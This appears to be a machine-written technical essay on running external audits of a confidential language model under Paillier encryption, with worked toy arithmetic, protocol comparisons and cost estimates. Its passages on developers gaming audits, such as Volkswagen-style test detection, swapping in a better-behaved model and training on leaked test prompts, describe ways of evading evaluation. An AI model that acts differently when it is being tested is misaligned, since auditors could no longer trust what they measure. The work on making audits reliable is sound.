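# Auditing a confidential AI model under Paillier encryption

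## The audit problem and how Paillier encryption works

An external audit of an AI model is a test by people who do not work for the company that built it. Paillier encryption, which the cryptographer Pascal Paillier published in 1999, lets someone add encrypted numbers together and multiply them by unencrypted numbers without being able to read the encrypted ones. Running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying and adding, so in principle an auditor could test a model whose inner numbers stay encrypted throughout, or a company could run a test whose questions it cannot read.

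### What each side hides

The developer owns the model and wants to keep its weights secret. Weights are the learned numbers that define a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars and note that national security has become a second reason to guard them. Auditors outside the company therefore rarely get the weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no case of a developer giving an external evaluator a readable copy of a leading model's weights to protect the evaluator's test questions.

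The auditor also has to keep its test prompts secret, meaning the questions or instructions it will give the model. If the developer gets them, they may end up in the next model's training data, by accident or on purpose, and a high score will then show only that the model was trained on the test. Trask and colleagues cite one study that found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of 31 models, and another in which larger models had more inflated scores. Some prompts are also dangerous in themselves. For example, a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack may contain a lot of information about cyberattacks.

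The usual arrangement protects the developer's weights but not the auditor's prompts. The auditor sends prompts to the developer's servers and gets answers back, so the weights stay there, but the servers receive every prompt in readable form. Some developers promise not to keep records, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that an auditor cannot check this promise. They add that the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark therefore ran OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld the fully private set.

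Their paper defines the conflict using two sets for each party. The private set is the information a party holds and wants to keep from the other. The required set is the information it may demand from the other so that the evaluation can go ahead. A privacy problem exists when something one party requires is in the other's private set. If this happens in both directions, the parties have a mutual privacy problem. Information here covers files such as weights and datasets, knowledge of what the other party is doing, and assurances, such as confirmation that what the developer supplied is accurate.

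Bucknall and colleagues concede that the developer may not need to read the auditor's prompts, but it will want to know that the auditor is staying within agreed limits, and monitoring the auditor's activity is the obvious way to check. Computing the model's answer also requires both the prompt and the weights, so whichever machine does it must have both in some form. Cryptography can help because that form need not be readable. The auditor wants the answer, not the weights, and the developer's machine can process a prompt without anyone at the company understanding it.

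One objection is that secrecy on the auditor's side makes audits worse. After an audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can give most of that help by telling the auditor more about the model, which duplicates some effort but preserves the auditor's independence. As a warning, they cite Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI developer would not need such software, since it usually knows when an audit is taking place. Still, many useful audits use questions that are already public, and in those audits only the weights need to be hidden.

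### What a neural network computes

The models in question are neural networks, which turn their input into a list of numbers and put the list through a long series of steps, each of which produces a new list. These intermediate numbers are called activations. They change with every prompt, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has about eight billion weights. Because Meta published them, the model's exact dimensions are public, which makes it a convenient stand-in for a confidential model of similar size.

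Most of the arithmetic happens in linear layers. A linear layer multiplies activations by weights and adds up the results. With two activations, 3 and 4, and two weights, 2 and 5, one output is 2 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 26. A real layer computes thousands of such weighted sums, each over thousands of activations. Its weights form a table, or matrix, with one row for each output.

The linear layers are separated by nonlinear steps, which are any operations other than weighted sums. ReLU, one of the simplest, replaces every negative number with zero. Softmax converts a list of scores into positive fractions that add up to one. Normalisation rescales a list to keep its numbers within a manageable range. Multiplying one activation by another is also nonlinear, because neither factor is a fixed weight. A network needs these steps because any number of consecutive linear layers is equivalent to a single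 linear layer with different weights.

In *PINFER*, a set of protocols for running models on encrypted data, Joye and Petitcolas (2019) write the simplest models in a form that shows this division. The model computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a function g to the sum. In logistic regression, g squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1 that serves as a probability. A deep network repeats this pattern in every layer, so the amount of encrypted computation grows with the number of layers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) counts one encrypted matrix multiplication per layer for every test input, and instead uses a private lookup in a table of the model's predictions because it is considerably faster.

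### Keys, encryption and decryption

Paillier encryption is a public-key system, so anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. A number to be encrypted is called a plaintext, and its encrypted form is called a ciphertext. All the arithmetic is modular, meaning that each result is replaced by its remainder after division by a fixed number. For example, 42 mod 35 is 7.

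To make a key, the key holder picks two large random primes p and q of equal length and computes

n = p × q

λ = the least common multiple of p − 1 and q − 1

μ = the number for which λ × μ mod n = 1.

The public key is n. The private key is λ together with μ, and anybody who knows p and q can work out both.

To encrypt a plaintext m, a whole number from 0 to n − 1, the sender picks a random number r below n that shares no factor with n, and computes

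c = (1 + mn) · r^n mod n².

*Public-Key Cryptosystems Based on Composite Degree Residuosity Classes* (Paillier, 1999), which introduced the scheme, uses g^m in place of 1 + mn, where g is a base that the key holder chooses. Setting g = 1 + n makes the two expressions equal modulo n², because every other term in the expansion of (1 + n)^m is a multiple of n². This choice replaces the slow exponentiation g^m with a single multiplication, though the sender must still compute r^n. According to Paillier's later overview, *Composite-Residuosity Based Cryptography*, it does not change the scheme's security.

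The factor r^n masks the plaintext m. Without it, anyone could subtract 1 from the ciphertext, divide by n and read m. Because r is random, the same plaintext also encrypts differently each time. This is especially important for weights, since developers often store them in a compact format that allows only 256 different values. If each value always produced the same ciphertext, an auditor could encrypt all 256 and identify each weight by matching ciphertexts.

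Decryption removes the mask by raising the ciphertext to the power λ. For any permissible r, r^(nλ) mod n² equals 1, a consequence of a theorem of Carmichael's, so what remains is

c^λ mod n² = 1 + mλn mod n².

The key holder subtracts 1, divides by n, multiplies by μ to cancel λ, and takes the remainder modulo n. The result is m.

A toy key makes the whole process small enough to check by hand. With p = 5 and q = 7, n = 35 and n² = 1225. λ is the least common multiple of 4 and 6, which is 12, and μ is 3, because 12 × 3 = 36 and 36 mod 35 = 1. Three encryptions under this key follow.

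| Plaintext m | Random r | 1 + 35m | r^35 mod 1225 | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 106 | 18 | 683 |
| 4 | 3 | 141 | 607 | 1062 |
| 3 | 3 | 106 | 607 | 642 |

The plaintext 3 appears twice, encrypted as 683 and as 642, and the two ciphertexts have no visible connection. To decrypt 683, the key holder computes 683^12 mod 1225 = 36, subtracts 1 to get 35, divides by 35 to get 1, and multiplies by 3 to get the plaintext, 3.

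### Why the encryption is hard to break

Anyone who factors n can compute λ and decrypt every ciphertext. Factoring n = 35 is trivial, but nobody has a practical method for an n of the size used in real encryption. Google DeepMind's agents recently made 1024-bit keys cheaper to attack, but keys of 2048 bits and more remain secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). A large quantum computer could factor n. The much-discussed AI result of November 2026 concerns a different family of problems, on structured lattices, and poses no imminent danger to current encryption (Aaronson, 2026, *Now It Can Be Told*).

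Paillier encryption relies on the decisional composite residuosity assumption, which is related to the assumption that factoring is hard, but not the same. A number is an n-th residue modulo n² if it equals y^n mod n² for some y. The assumption is that no efficient method can tell n-th residues from other numbers without the factors of n. Every encryption of 0 is an n-th residue, because 1 + 0 × n is 1 and only the mask r^n is left. Encryptions of other plaintexts are never n-th residues.

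Suppose an attacker knows that 683 encrypts either 3 or 4. Dividing 683 by 1 + 3n modulo 1225 gives 18, which is an n-th residue because it equals 2^35 mod 1225. Dividing by 1 + 4n instead gives a number that is not an n-th residue. An attacker who could recognise n-th residues would therefore know that the plaintext was 3. Paillier proved that the scheme hides which of two known messages a ciphertext contains if and only if the residuosity assumption is true.

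Anyone who can factor n can recognise residues. It is not known whether the converse holds, and Paillier expressed serious doubts that the two problems are equivalent. An attack might therefore break the encryption without making factoring any easier. Calling Paillier encryption "as secure as factoring" slightly overstates its security, although people choose key sizes based on how hard it is to factor n.

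### Adding and scaling encrypted numbers

Multiply two ciphertexts, one of m₁ with randomness r₁ and one of m₂ with randomness r₂. The masks combine into (r₁r₂)^n, which is a mask of the same kind. The rest is

(1 + m₁n)(1 + m₂n) = 1 + (m₁ + m₂)n + m₁m₂n².

The last term is a multiple of n², so it vanishes modulo n². The result is a valid encryption of m₁ + m₂, computed using only the public key.

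With the toy key, someone can multiply the two ciphertexts without knowing the numbers they encrypt. The product is 683 × 1062 = 725,346, and its remainder modulo 1225 is 146. To decrypt, the key holder computes 146^12 mod 1225 = 491, subtracts 1, divides by 35 to get 14, and multiplies by 3 to get 42. The remainder of 42 modulo 35 is 7, the sum of 3 and 4.

Scaling follows from adding. Raising a ciphertext to a known power k multiplies it by itself k times over, which adds its plaintext to itself k times over:

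c^k mod n² = (1 + kmn) · (r^k)^n mod n².

This is an encryption of km. Together, the two operations can compute a weighted sum. Given the ciphertexts 683 and 1062 and the readable numbers 2 and 5, anyone can compute 683² × 1062⁵ mod 1225 = 1098, which decrypts to 26. That is the output of the small linear layer above, with the activations 3 and 4 encrypted and the weights 2 and 5 readable. The arithmetic would be the same if 3 and 4 were the weights and 2 and 5 the activations.

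Cryptographers call a scheme with these abilities additively homomorphic. Paillier also notes that anyone can multiply a ciphertext by a fresh mask s^n, which changes the ciphertext but not its plaintext. A party that has computed a weighted sum with secret weights should do this before returning the result. Otherwise, the combined mask depends only on the original random numbers and the weights, which were used as exponents on the incoming ciphertexts, and a key holder who knows those random numbers can use the mask to test guesses about the weights.

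All sums are modulo n, so with the toy key, 7 × 3 + 5 × 4 gives 6 instead of 41. A real n has more than 600 digits, which makes overflow easy to avoid and leaves room for the upper half of the range to represent negative numbers. Fractions must be multiplied by a fixed scale factor and rounded to whole numbers before encryption, as Joye and Petitcolas describe.

### The missing multiplication

No known public operation turns encryptions of m₁ and m₂ into an encryption of m₁ × m₂. Multiplying the ciphertexts does produce m₁m₂ in the expansion above, but as a multiple of n², so it disappears modulo n². Raising one ciphertext to the power of the other multiplies the first plaintext by the second *ciphertext* instead of the second plaintext. In the toy case, with plaintexts 3 and 4, the result decrypts to 3 × 1062 mod 35 = 1 instead of 12. Raising the first ciphertext to the power m₂ would work,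 but it requires knowing m₂.

No one knows how to multiply two Paillier-encrypted numbers without the private key, but it hasn't been proven impossible. If someone found a way, Paillier would become a fully homomorphic scheme, one that allows both addition and multiplication of encrypted numbers. Other fully homomorphic schemes exist, but they have their own drawbacks. The holder of the private key can decrypt both numbers, multiply them and encrypt the product.

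This restriction affects a neural network in two ways. In a linear layer, the computing party must be able to read one factor in each product of a weight and an activation, so the weights and activations cannot both stay encrypted. Someone with only the public key also cannot compute the nonlinear steps at all. ReLU, for example, depends on whether a number is negative, which the encryption hides.

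### What an audit has to deliver

Weight secrecy means that the auditor learns nothing about the weights from the audit beyond what the agreed results reveal. Joye and Petitcolas treat some leakage through a model's outputs as unavoidable, and suggest rounding the outputs or adding noise to limit it. Hiding the weights also doesn't automatically hide the number and size of the layers, which Bucknall and colleagues list as a separate commercial secret.

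The auditor, in turn, needs to keep the prompts secret from the developer, and preferably the answers too, since an answer often reveals the question. Paillier can help protect both the model and the prompts, because each requires keeping certain numbers unreadable to someone without the key.

The auditor also needs a correct result, meaning the one the model would really have produced on that prompt. Paillier encryption alone does not guarantee this, and the property that makes it useful also makes cheating easy. Suppose the party doing the addition in the toy example returns 543 instead of 146. The key holder decrypts it to 30 instead of 7 and cannot tell from the ciphertext that anything is wrong. Joye and Petitcolas avoid this problem by assuming that both parties are semi-honest, meaning they follow the protocol correctly but try to learn what they can from the messages they see. That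 may be reasonable for a company buying predictions from a supplier, but an auditor whose job is to check the developer can hardly assume it.

Finally, the auditor needs proof that the test ran on the right model. A developer could encrypt the weights of a different, better-behaved model, carry out every later step faithfully, and return results that are correct but irrelevant. A scheme can protect privacy without providing this proof. In one published scheme for auditing a model's fairness, the developer keeps its model and the auditor discloses nothing, but the developer supplies both the test data and the model's predictions on them. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) reviews the scheme and asks whether a developer with this much influence over the data could mount an even simpler attack than those it already studies. Bucknall and colleagues propose giving each version of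 a model an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its contents. But an identifier that the developer merely announces proves little. The auditor needs evidence tying it both to the weights tested and to the weights later used to answer the public's questions.

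## Choosing which side encrypts

The party computing a linear layer must be able to read either the weights or the activations, so the audit can run in two ways. In the weights-encrypted arrangement, the developer encrypts the weights and the auditor computes on them. In the prompts-encrypted arrangement, the auditor encrypts its inputs and the developer computes on them with its unencrypted weights.

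### The two arrangements

When the developer encrypts the weights, it makes the keys, keeps the private one, and gives the auditor the public key and an encrypted copy of every weight. The auditor uses its unencrypted prompts as the known multipliers and gets a ciphertext that only the developer can decrypt.

n1analytics' *Distributed machine learning and partially homomorphic encryption (part 2)* (2017) shows this working on a spam filter. Alice owns the filter, which gives a weight to each of 7,994 words, and Bob owns some emails. Alice encrypts the weights with Paillier and sends them to Bob. He multiplies each weight by the number of times the word appears in an email, adds up the results and returns the encrypted total. Alice decrypts it, and its sign tells her whether the email is spam. Bob never finds out, which in this example is deliberate.

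An auditor wants the answer and would rather the developer didn't have it. The auditor can add a secret random number to the encrypted total before sending it to the developer for decryption, then subtract that number from the decrypted value it gets back. Cryptographers call this blinding.

Blinding also protects the auditor from a dishonest developer. Bowditch, Abramson and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy-preserving Surveillance Methods using Homomorphic Encryption*, imagine a government agency that puts an encrypted classifier on citizens' phones to detect pro-ISIS messages. They tested a Paillier version with 44,000 word counts. They admit that the agency could read everyone's messages by secretly installing an encrypted identity function, which returns its input, but they assume it doesn't want to.

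Paillier would make this easy. If the agency sets the weights to 1, 1,000, 1,000,000 and so on, each group of three digits in the total is a word count. With a 2048-bit key, a single total can hold about 200 counts. The phone's owner would see only ciphertexts that look like any others.

When the prompts are encrypted, the roles are reversed. The auditor makes the keys and sends encrypted activations, and the developer computes the weighted sums using its own weights as the exponents. *2P-DNN* (2018), a Paillier design for neural networks, handles its linear layers this way. To add each layer's constant, it multiplies in an encryption of that constant. The developer returns the result, which the auditor decrypts. The weights never leave the developer's machines, and the developer can't read the prompts or the answers, though it learns how long they are.

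If the developer encrypts the model's eight billion weights and hands them over, it can't take them back, and someone who later breaks the encryption could read them. If the auditor encrypts its prompts instead, the same risk applies to its test questions.

Most published protocols encrypt the inputs. *Popcorn* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2021) uses Paillier alone, while *Cerium* (2025) and *Fiona* (2026) use fully homomorphic encryption. Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy (2025), whose toolkit *FHEON* runs image classifiers on encrypted data, describe readable weights on the server as typical. They say the toolkit could be extended to encrypted weights, but they don't pursue this. These systems are for companies that sell predictions to customers with private data and already have the weights on their own servers. People who ask about audits usually have in mind the other arrangement, in which the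 developer gives outsiders an encrypted model to test.

### Two layers with encrypted weights

A language model first splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a table of weights called the embedding table. In Llama-3.1-8B the table has 128,256 rows, one for each possible token, and each row contains 4,096 numbers. If the developer has encrypted the table, the auditor can still do the lookup because it knows its own tokens and can pick out the right rows.

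The embedding rows that the auditor looks up become the activations, and they are ciphertexts. The weights of the next layer are also ciphertexts, so the auditor can't multiply the two together. The lookup already counts as the one encrypted matrix multiplication that Paillier allows, because it is equivalent to multiplying the embedding table by a list with a 1 in the token's position and 0 everywhere else. Disclosing the embedding table would let the auditor multiply by one more matrix. The table contains 525 million weights, or about 6.5% of the model.

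With the toy key from the previous section, the arithmetic fails at the second layer. Suppose the first layer has the weights 3 and 4, encrypted as 683 and 1062, and the auditor's readable inputs are 2 and 1. The auditor computes 683² × 1062 mod 1225 = 493, a correct encryption of 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. The second layer has a single weight, 3, encrypted as 642, so the output should be 30. As before, neither way of combining the two ciphertexts works. Multiplying 493 by 642 gives an encryption of 13, and raising 493 to the power 642 gives an encryption of 15. To get an encryption of 30, the auditor would have to raise 493 to the power 3, but it can't because it has only the encrypted weight.

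The same numbers cause no trouble in the prompts-encrypted arrangement. The auditor's inputs, 3 and 4, are encrypted as 683 and 1062, and the developer's first-layer weights are 2 and 1. The developer also gets 493 as the first layer's encrypted output. Because it knows its second-layer weight is 3, it can compute 493³ mod 1225 = 1007, which the auditor decrypts to 30. The developer could compute a third and fourth layer in the same way.

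This difference holds for linear layers of any size. Each output of a two-layer linear network is a sum of products of a second-layer weight, a first-layer weight and an input. If the weights are encrypted, each product contains two encrypted numbers, and with ten layers it would contain ten. If only the inputs are encrypted, each product contains one encrypted number, however many layers there are.

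A developer could get around the limit in a purely linear network by merging its matrices into one before encryption, but the nonlinear steps in a useful network prevent this.

Encrypted prompts make the lookup harder, however, because the auditor can't name the rows it wants without revealing its prompt. For each token, it could instead send an encrypted list of 128,256 numbers, all 0 except for a single 1. The developer would then multiply the list by the table, which takes about 525 million exponentiations per token. Here too, the developer could solve the problem by disclosing the embedding table, because the auditor could then do the lookup itself and encrypt the result.

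### Why the auditor cannot work alone

After multiplying by one encrypted weight matrix, the auditor holds ciphertexts that it can't read or use in the next layer. It can't be given the private key to decrypt them, because that key would also decrypt the weights. So the auditor has to blind its results and send them to the developer, who holds the private key. The two sides can then continue with additive shares, which are two random-looking numbers, one held by each party, that sum to the real value.

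They have to do this at least once per layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 main layers, each containing several matrices, and goes through all of them again for every token it generates. The auditor therefore can't run an encrypted copy of the weights offline. The developer knows when the auditor is testing and roughly how much, and can end the audit by not replying.

A fully homomorphic scheme would let the auditor compute every layer alone, but the auditor would still need the developer's key to read the answer. *360 Privacy for Machine Learning*, by Zama, which makes such software, gives three reasons against encrypting the weights. First, encrypting both the model and the inputs raises the question of whose key to use. Second, multiplying two ciphertexts is orders of magnitude slower than multiplying a ciphertext by a readable number. Encrypting the weights causes this slowdown even when the inputs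 are readable, because the first layer's outputs are encrypted. Third, a user with unlimited queries could still work out a lot about the model from its answers. Zama recommends leaving the weights readable on a server that the model's owner trusts.

When the prompts are encrypted, nonlinear steps also require both parties, but the auditor has the key and can do those steps itself. Galanopoulos, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model*, ran a complete small DNA language model this way, with 12 layers and about 100 million weights. The server did the linear algebra on ciphertexts. At each nonlinear step, the owner of the DNA sequence decrypted the activations, computed the exact function and encrypted the result. Classifying one sequence of 103 tokens took 6,683 seconds, nearly two hours, and gave the same label as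 the unencrypted model. They used CKKS, a fully homomorphic scheme for approximate arithmetic, because parts of a language model multiply activations by each other.

They don't claim to protect the model. Someone who sees the activations before and after each linear stretch can recover its weights by ordinary regression, one stretch at a time. That may be acceptable for a genetics service, but not for a developer who wants to keep its weights secret. A confidential audit therefore has to hide the intermediate activations from the auditor as well, even though the auditor's own prompts produced them.

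### Earlier attempts to encrypt a model

In the blog post *Building Safe A.I.*, Andrew Trask (iamtrask, 2017) proposed encrypting a neural network's weights. He wanted to protect models from theft and to keep a very capable AI under control by making its outputs unreadable without a human's key. In his demonstration, he trained an encrypted network to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It reached 75.6% accuracy on about the first thousand training reviews, processing about two reviews per second.

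This demonstration used Efficient Integer Vector Homomorphic Encryption, not Paillier. The network adds up the encrypted rows for the words in a review, then multiplies the total by a second encrypted matrix. Paillier can do the first step but not the second. iamtrask picked the scheme because it was easy to explain, and warned that it might be less secure than the alternatives.

*Safe crime detection* (Trask, June 2017) suggested using encrypted networks for surveillance, which Bowditch and colleagues later tested. n1analytics credits Trask as the inspiration for its spam filter, but switched to Paillier. The filter has only one layer, the most that Paillier can compute without help from the key holder.

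*ProteiNN* (Bozdemir, Ermis and Önen, 2020) encrypts both the weights and the inputs. A company places an encrypted model on a cloud server, and customers such as hospitals send the server encrypted queries. Everything is encrypted under the key of a trusted third party, which takes no part after the initial set-up. The company then uses proxy re-encryption to convert the answer into a ciphertext that only the customer can read. *ProteiNN* uses BFV, a fully homomorphic scheme.

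The test model detects irregular heartbeats and has about 1,200 weights. One classification took 26.3 seconds, compared with 1.81 seconds when the weights were unencrypted. Llama-3.1-8B is more than six million times larger. The scheme could have run without the model's owner, but the company takes part twice in every query so that it can control who uses its model. An AI developer would probably want the same control. The design also needs a third party that both sides trust to hold a key that can decrypt everything.

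*FHE for Open Model Audits* (2024), a blog post by a self-described beginner in the field, addresses audits and encrypts the test questions. It proposes splitting the private key between the developer and the auditor, so that they must decrypt together, and decrypting only the final accuracy score. The developer wouldn't see the questions, and the auditor wouldn't see which ones the model got wrong. The author concedes that the full version is impractical.

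### Which arrangement suits which audit

If the test questions are already public, ordinary access through the developer's server is enough to keep the weights secret, so encrypting them is worthwhile only as a check on the developer. The auditor does the linear arithmetic itself, and the encrypted weights act as a commitment, a published value that fixes a secret so that the developer can't change it later. This is useful because, as Bucknall and colleagues explain, a model that does well in an audit may be less useful commercially, which gives a developer a motive to test one version and sell another. But the commitment fixes only the weights used in the audit and doesn't show that the public gets the same ones.

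If the questions are secret, encrypting the prompts is the better starting point, because linear layers can then follow one another without a decryption in between. The weakness is that the auditor cannot see the developer do the arithmetic, and neither *Cerium* nor the protocols of Joye and Petitcolas protect against a server that returns false results.

| Requirement | Weights encrypted | Prompts encrypted |
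|---|---|---|
| Weights stay secret | Yes, while the encryption holds and the auditor can't read intermediate results | Yes, if the auditor can't read intermediate results |
| Prompts and answers stay secret | Only if the auditor blinds everything it sends for decryption | Yes, apart from length and timing |
| Results are correct | Partly: the auditor does the linear layers, but the developer could falsify decryptions | No: the developer could falsify the linear layers |
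| The right model was tested | Partly: the weights are fixed for the audit, but not tied to the public model | No: the developer could change models between prompts |
| Best use | Public questions, distrusted developer | Secret questions, developer trusted to compute honestly |

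## Encrypting the weights and computing the linear layers

To encrypt a model, the developer converts each weight to an integer, chooses a key, packs several weights into each plaintext and encrypts the plaintexts. The auditor can then compute a linear layer on its own, using its inputs as exponents. An auditor that encrypts its prompts follows the same steps with activations instead of weights.

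### Turning weights into whole numbers

Most weights are small fractions, and many are negative, but Paillier encrypts whole numbers from 0 to n − 1. Joye and Petitcolas multiply each fraction by 2^P, where P is the number of binary places they want to keep, and drop the remaining fraction. If P is 8, a weight of 0.35 becomes 89, because 0.35 × 256 = 89.6, and an input of 0.5 becomes 128. The product, 89 × 128 = 11,392, contains the scale factor twice. Dividing it by 256² gives 0.1738, close to the exact answer of 0.175.

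Paillier encryption doesn't allow encrypted numbers to be rounded, so the extra factor of 256 stays in the result until someone decrypts it. The sum within one linear layer is still correct because every product in it has the same scale.

Developers who store weights in eight bits usually give each row of a matrix its own scale, so that the largest weight in the row becomes about 127. This suits encryption because the auditor can add up the row in whole numbers, and the scale multiplies only the total. Some compact formats use a separate scale for each short block within a row, so the auditor would have to keep a separate total for each block.

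A negative number −k is encoded as n − k. With the toy key, where n = 35, a weight of −3 becomes 32, and encrypting it with r = 2 gives 578. If the other weight is 4, encrypted as 1062, and the inputs are 2 and 1, the auditor computes 578² × 1062 mod 1225 = 458. The developer decrypts this to 33, which represents −2, the correct value of (−3 × 2) + (4 × 1).

Inputs can be negative too. For an input of −2, the auditor could use n − 2 as the exponent, but with a real key that exponent would be about 2,000 bits long. It is much faster to raise each ciphertext with a negative input to the input's absolute value, multiply the results, and take the modular inverse of the product. The inverse is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by the product modulo n², and the auditor needs only one per output.

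### Computing one layer

In the earlier toy example, with encrypted weights 3 and 4 and inputs 2 and 1, the auditor computed 683² × 1062 mod 1225 = 493, which the developer decrypts to 10. A real layer repeats this calculation for every output, with more terms. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the encrypted weights in one row and x₁, x₂ and so on are the inputs, the encrypted output is

c₁^x₁ × c₂^x₂ × … × c₄₀₉₆^x₄₀₉₆ mod n².

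*SwaNN* (Tillem, Bozdemir and Önen), a protocol for running image classifiers on private pictures, uses the same formula with the roles reversed. The client encrypts the picture, and the server uses its unencrypted weights as exponents.

### Storage

The usual minimum size for n today is 2048 bits. Ciphertexts are numbers modulo n², so each takes 4096 bits, or 512 bytes, however small the plaintext is. Llama-3.1-8B takes about 16 GB at two bytes per weight. If the developer encrypts all eight billion weights separately, the model grows to about 4.1 TB, or 256 times its original size.

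A 3072-bit key makes each ciphertext 768 bytes and the model about 6.2 TB. It also slows the arithmetic, because the time for a modular multiplication grows roughly with the square of the numbers' length. Multiplying numbers that are 1.5 times as long takes about 2.25 times the time.

### Packing several weights into one ciphertext

An eight-bit weight uses a tiny part of a plaintext that has room for 2048 bits. Packing uses more of that room by placing several small numbers side by side in one plaintext. The attack on the encrypted message classifier in the previous section similarly gave each word count its own group of digits.

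Take a layer with two outputs. The first has the weights 3 and 4, and the second has the weights 5 and 1. The developer packs the two weights that apply to the first input as 3,005, and the two that apply to the second input as 4,001. With inputs of 2 and 1, the auditor's encrypted calculation gives

2 × 3,005 + 1 × 4,001 = 10,011.

The digits on the left give the first output, 10, and the last three give the second, 11. The auditor has computed both outputs with the work normally needed for one. The weights in a ciphertext must all apply to the same input, because raising the ciphertext to a power multiplies every weight inside it by the same number.

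Each slot has to be wide enough for the final total, or it will spill into the next slot. An eight-bit weight times an eight-bit input needs 16 bits, and adding up 4,096 such products can add another 12, which makes 28. A 32-bit slot is enough even for the longest sums in Llama-3.1-8B, which have 14,336 terms and need 30 bits. A 2048-bit n is smaller than 2^2048, so only 63 slots fit rather than 64.

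If the developer is going to return this layer's results to the auditor, the auditor can blind all 63 slots at once by adding a single random number below n. Most layers need wider slots, however, because the auditor's inputs are no longer small. After the first nonlinear step, each party holds an additive share of every activation. Write the activations as a + b, where a is the auditor's share and b is the developer's. For a weight matrix W,

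W(a + b) = Wa + Wb.

The developer computes Wb with its unencrypted weights, and the auditor computes Wa with the encrypted ones. To hide the activation, the auditor's share must look like a random 32-bit number even when the activation is small. The total therefore needs 32 + 8 + 12 = 52 bits.

The auditor must also blind each slot by adding a separate random number to it, so that the two parties each hold a share of each output. If the random number is 40 bits longer than the total, the developer has roughly one chance in a trillion of learning anything from the blinded total. The slot then needs 92 bits, plus one for a possible carry. Rounding up to 96 bits leaves enough room for the 14,336-term sums, and 21 of these slots fit in a ciphertext.

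Packing shrinks the encrypted model from 4.1 TB to about 65 GB with 63 slots per plaintext, or to about 196 GB with 21 wider slots. With packing, a longer key also adds almost no storage. A 3072-bit plaintext holds 31 of the wider slots, so the model takes up about 199 GB.

Packing takes little computation here because the developer does it before encryption, by shifting ordinary numbers. In Tillem and colleagues' protocol, packing happens later, when the server already has separate ciphertexts, so the server must do the shifting under encryption. In the Paillier-only version, packing and other optimisations together cut the client's time for the first nonlinear step from 12.7 seconds to 2.5, because the client had fewer ciphertexts to decrypt. The server's time rose from 15.8 seconds to 19.3.

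When the auditor encrypts its prompts, the slots can hold activations from different prompts, since the developer applies the same weights to all of them. A test with thousands of questions can easily fill the slots, but a single conversation can't, because the model must produce each token before it can start on the next.

### Time for one token

The auditor's main computational work is modular multiplication, and the number of multiplications depends on how it computes the powers. The simplest method raises each ciphertext to its power separately. For an eight-bit input, this takes about seven squarings and several other multiplications per weight.

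Sharing the squarings takes less computation. The auditor goes through the binary digits of all the inputs together, starting with the highest. For each digit, it squares the running product once and multiplies in every ciphertext whose input has a 1 in that position. On average half of the digits are 1s, so an eight-bit input needs about four multiplications per weight and a 32-bit share needs about 16. The squarings add little work per weight, because all the weights in the row share them. Tillem and colleagues used Lim and Lee's refinement of this method, which cut the server's time for their larger fully connected layer from 6.4 seconds to 3.8.

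Grouping the inputs by value reduces the work further. For example, the auditor multiplies all the ciphertexts whose input is 7, then raises the product to the seventh power. Eight-bit inputs produce at most 255 groups, and the auditor can apply all the powers with about 510 multiplications by working down from the largest value. A row of 4,096 weights then takes about 1.1 multiplications per weight. The auditor can treat a 32-bit share as four eight-bit pieces, which takes about 4.5 multiplications per weight.

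Tillem and colleagues' measurements on a small network that recognises handwritten digits give an estimate of the time for one 4096-bit modular multiplication. Two of the network's layers only add neighbouring ciphertexts, and each addition is one such multiplication. Going by the network's published dimensions, the two layers perform about 6,000 and 7,200 additions. They took 34 and 37 milliseconds, so each multiplication took between 5 and 6 microseconds.

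The table below assumes 5 microseconds and a 2048-bit key. It counts the 7.5 billion weights that multiply an activation for each token and leaves out the embedding table, where the model only looks up entries. A core-hour is one processor core working for an hour. The estimates cover only the auditor's linear arithmetic, not decryption, nonlinear steps or time spent sending messages.

| Auditor's inputs | Weights per ciphertext | Encrypted model | Core-hours per token, shared squarings | Core-hours per token, grouping |
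|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit readable numbers | 1 | 4.1 TB | 42 | 12 |
| 8-bit readable numbers | 63 | 65 GB | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 32-bit shares | 1 | 4.1 TB | 167 | 47 |
| 32-bit shares | 21 | 196 GB | 7.9 | 2.2 |

The last row is the realistic one for a language model with encrypted weights, since almost every layer works on shares. Each token takes 2.2 core-hours, or about two minutes on 64 cores. Tillem and colleagues used a desktop processor from 2012, so newer hardware should be faster, perhaps by a factor of two or three. A 3072-bit key would increase the computation time by about half, because the slower multiplications outweigh the benefit of the extra slots.

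The developer also has to encrypt the model once. Computing the mask r^n for each ciphertext takes about 2,400 multiplications, or 12 milliseconds. For the 382 million ciphertexts in the last row, that adds up to nearly 1,300 core-hours, which the developer can roughly halve by working modulo p² and q² separately. Without packing, encryption would take about 27,000 core-hours, or three years on one core.

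Compressing the model helps more when the prompts are encrypted than when the weights are. Wang and colleagues speed up their linear layers by setting unimportant weights to zero and limiting the rest to a few distinct values. A developer can skip the zeros because it can read the weights. An auditor with encrypted weights can't tell which ones are zero, so it must process them all unless the developer reveals their positions, which would disclose part of the model's structure.

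### What else is linear

An auditor can do several other useful things with ciphertexts, because they too consist of adding encrypted numbers and multiplying them by known ones.

Many networks add a constant, called a bias, to each output of a linear layer. The developer can encrypt the biases along with the weights. Llama-3.1-8B has no biases in its linear layers, but it uses residual sums throughout, which add a layer's input to its output. If the input and output are both encrypted, the auditor adds them by multiplying their ciphertexts.

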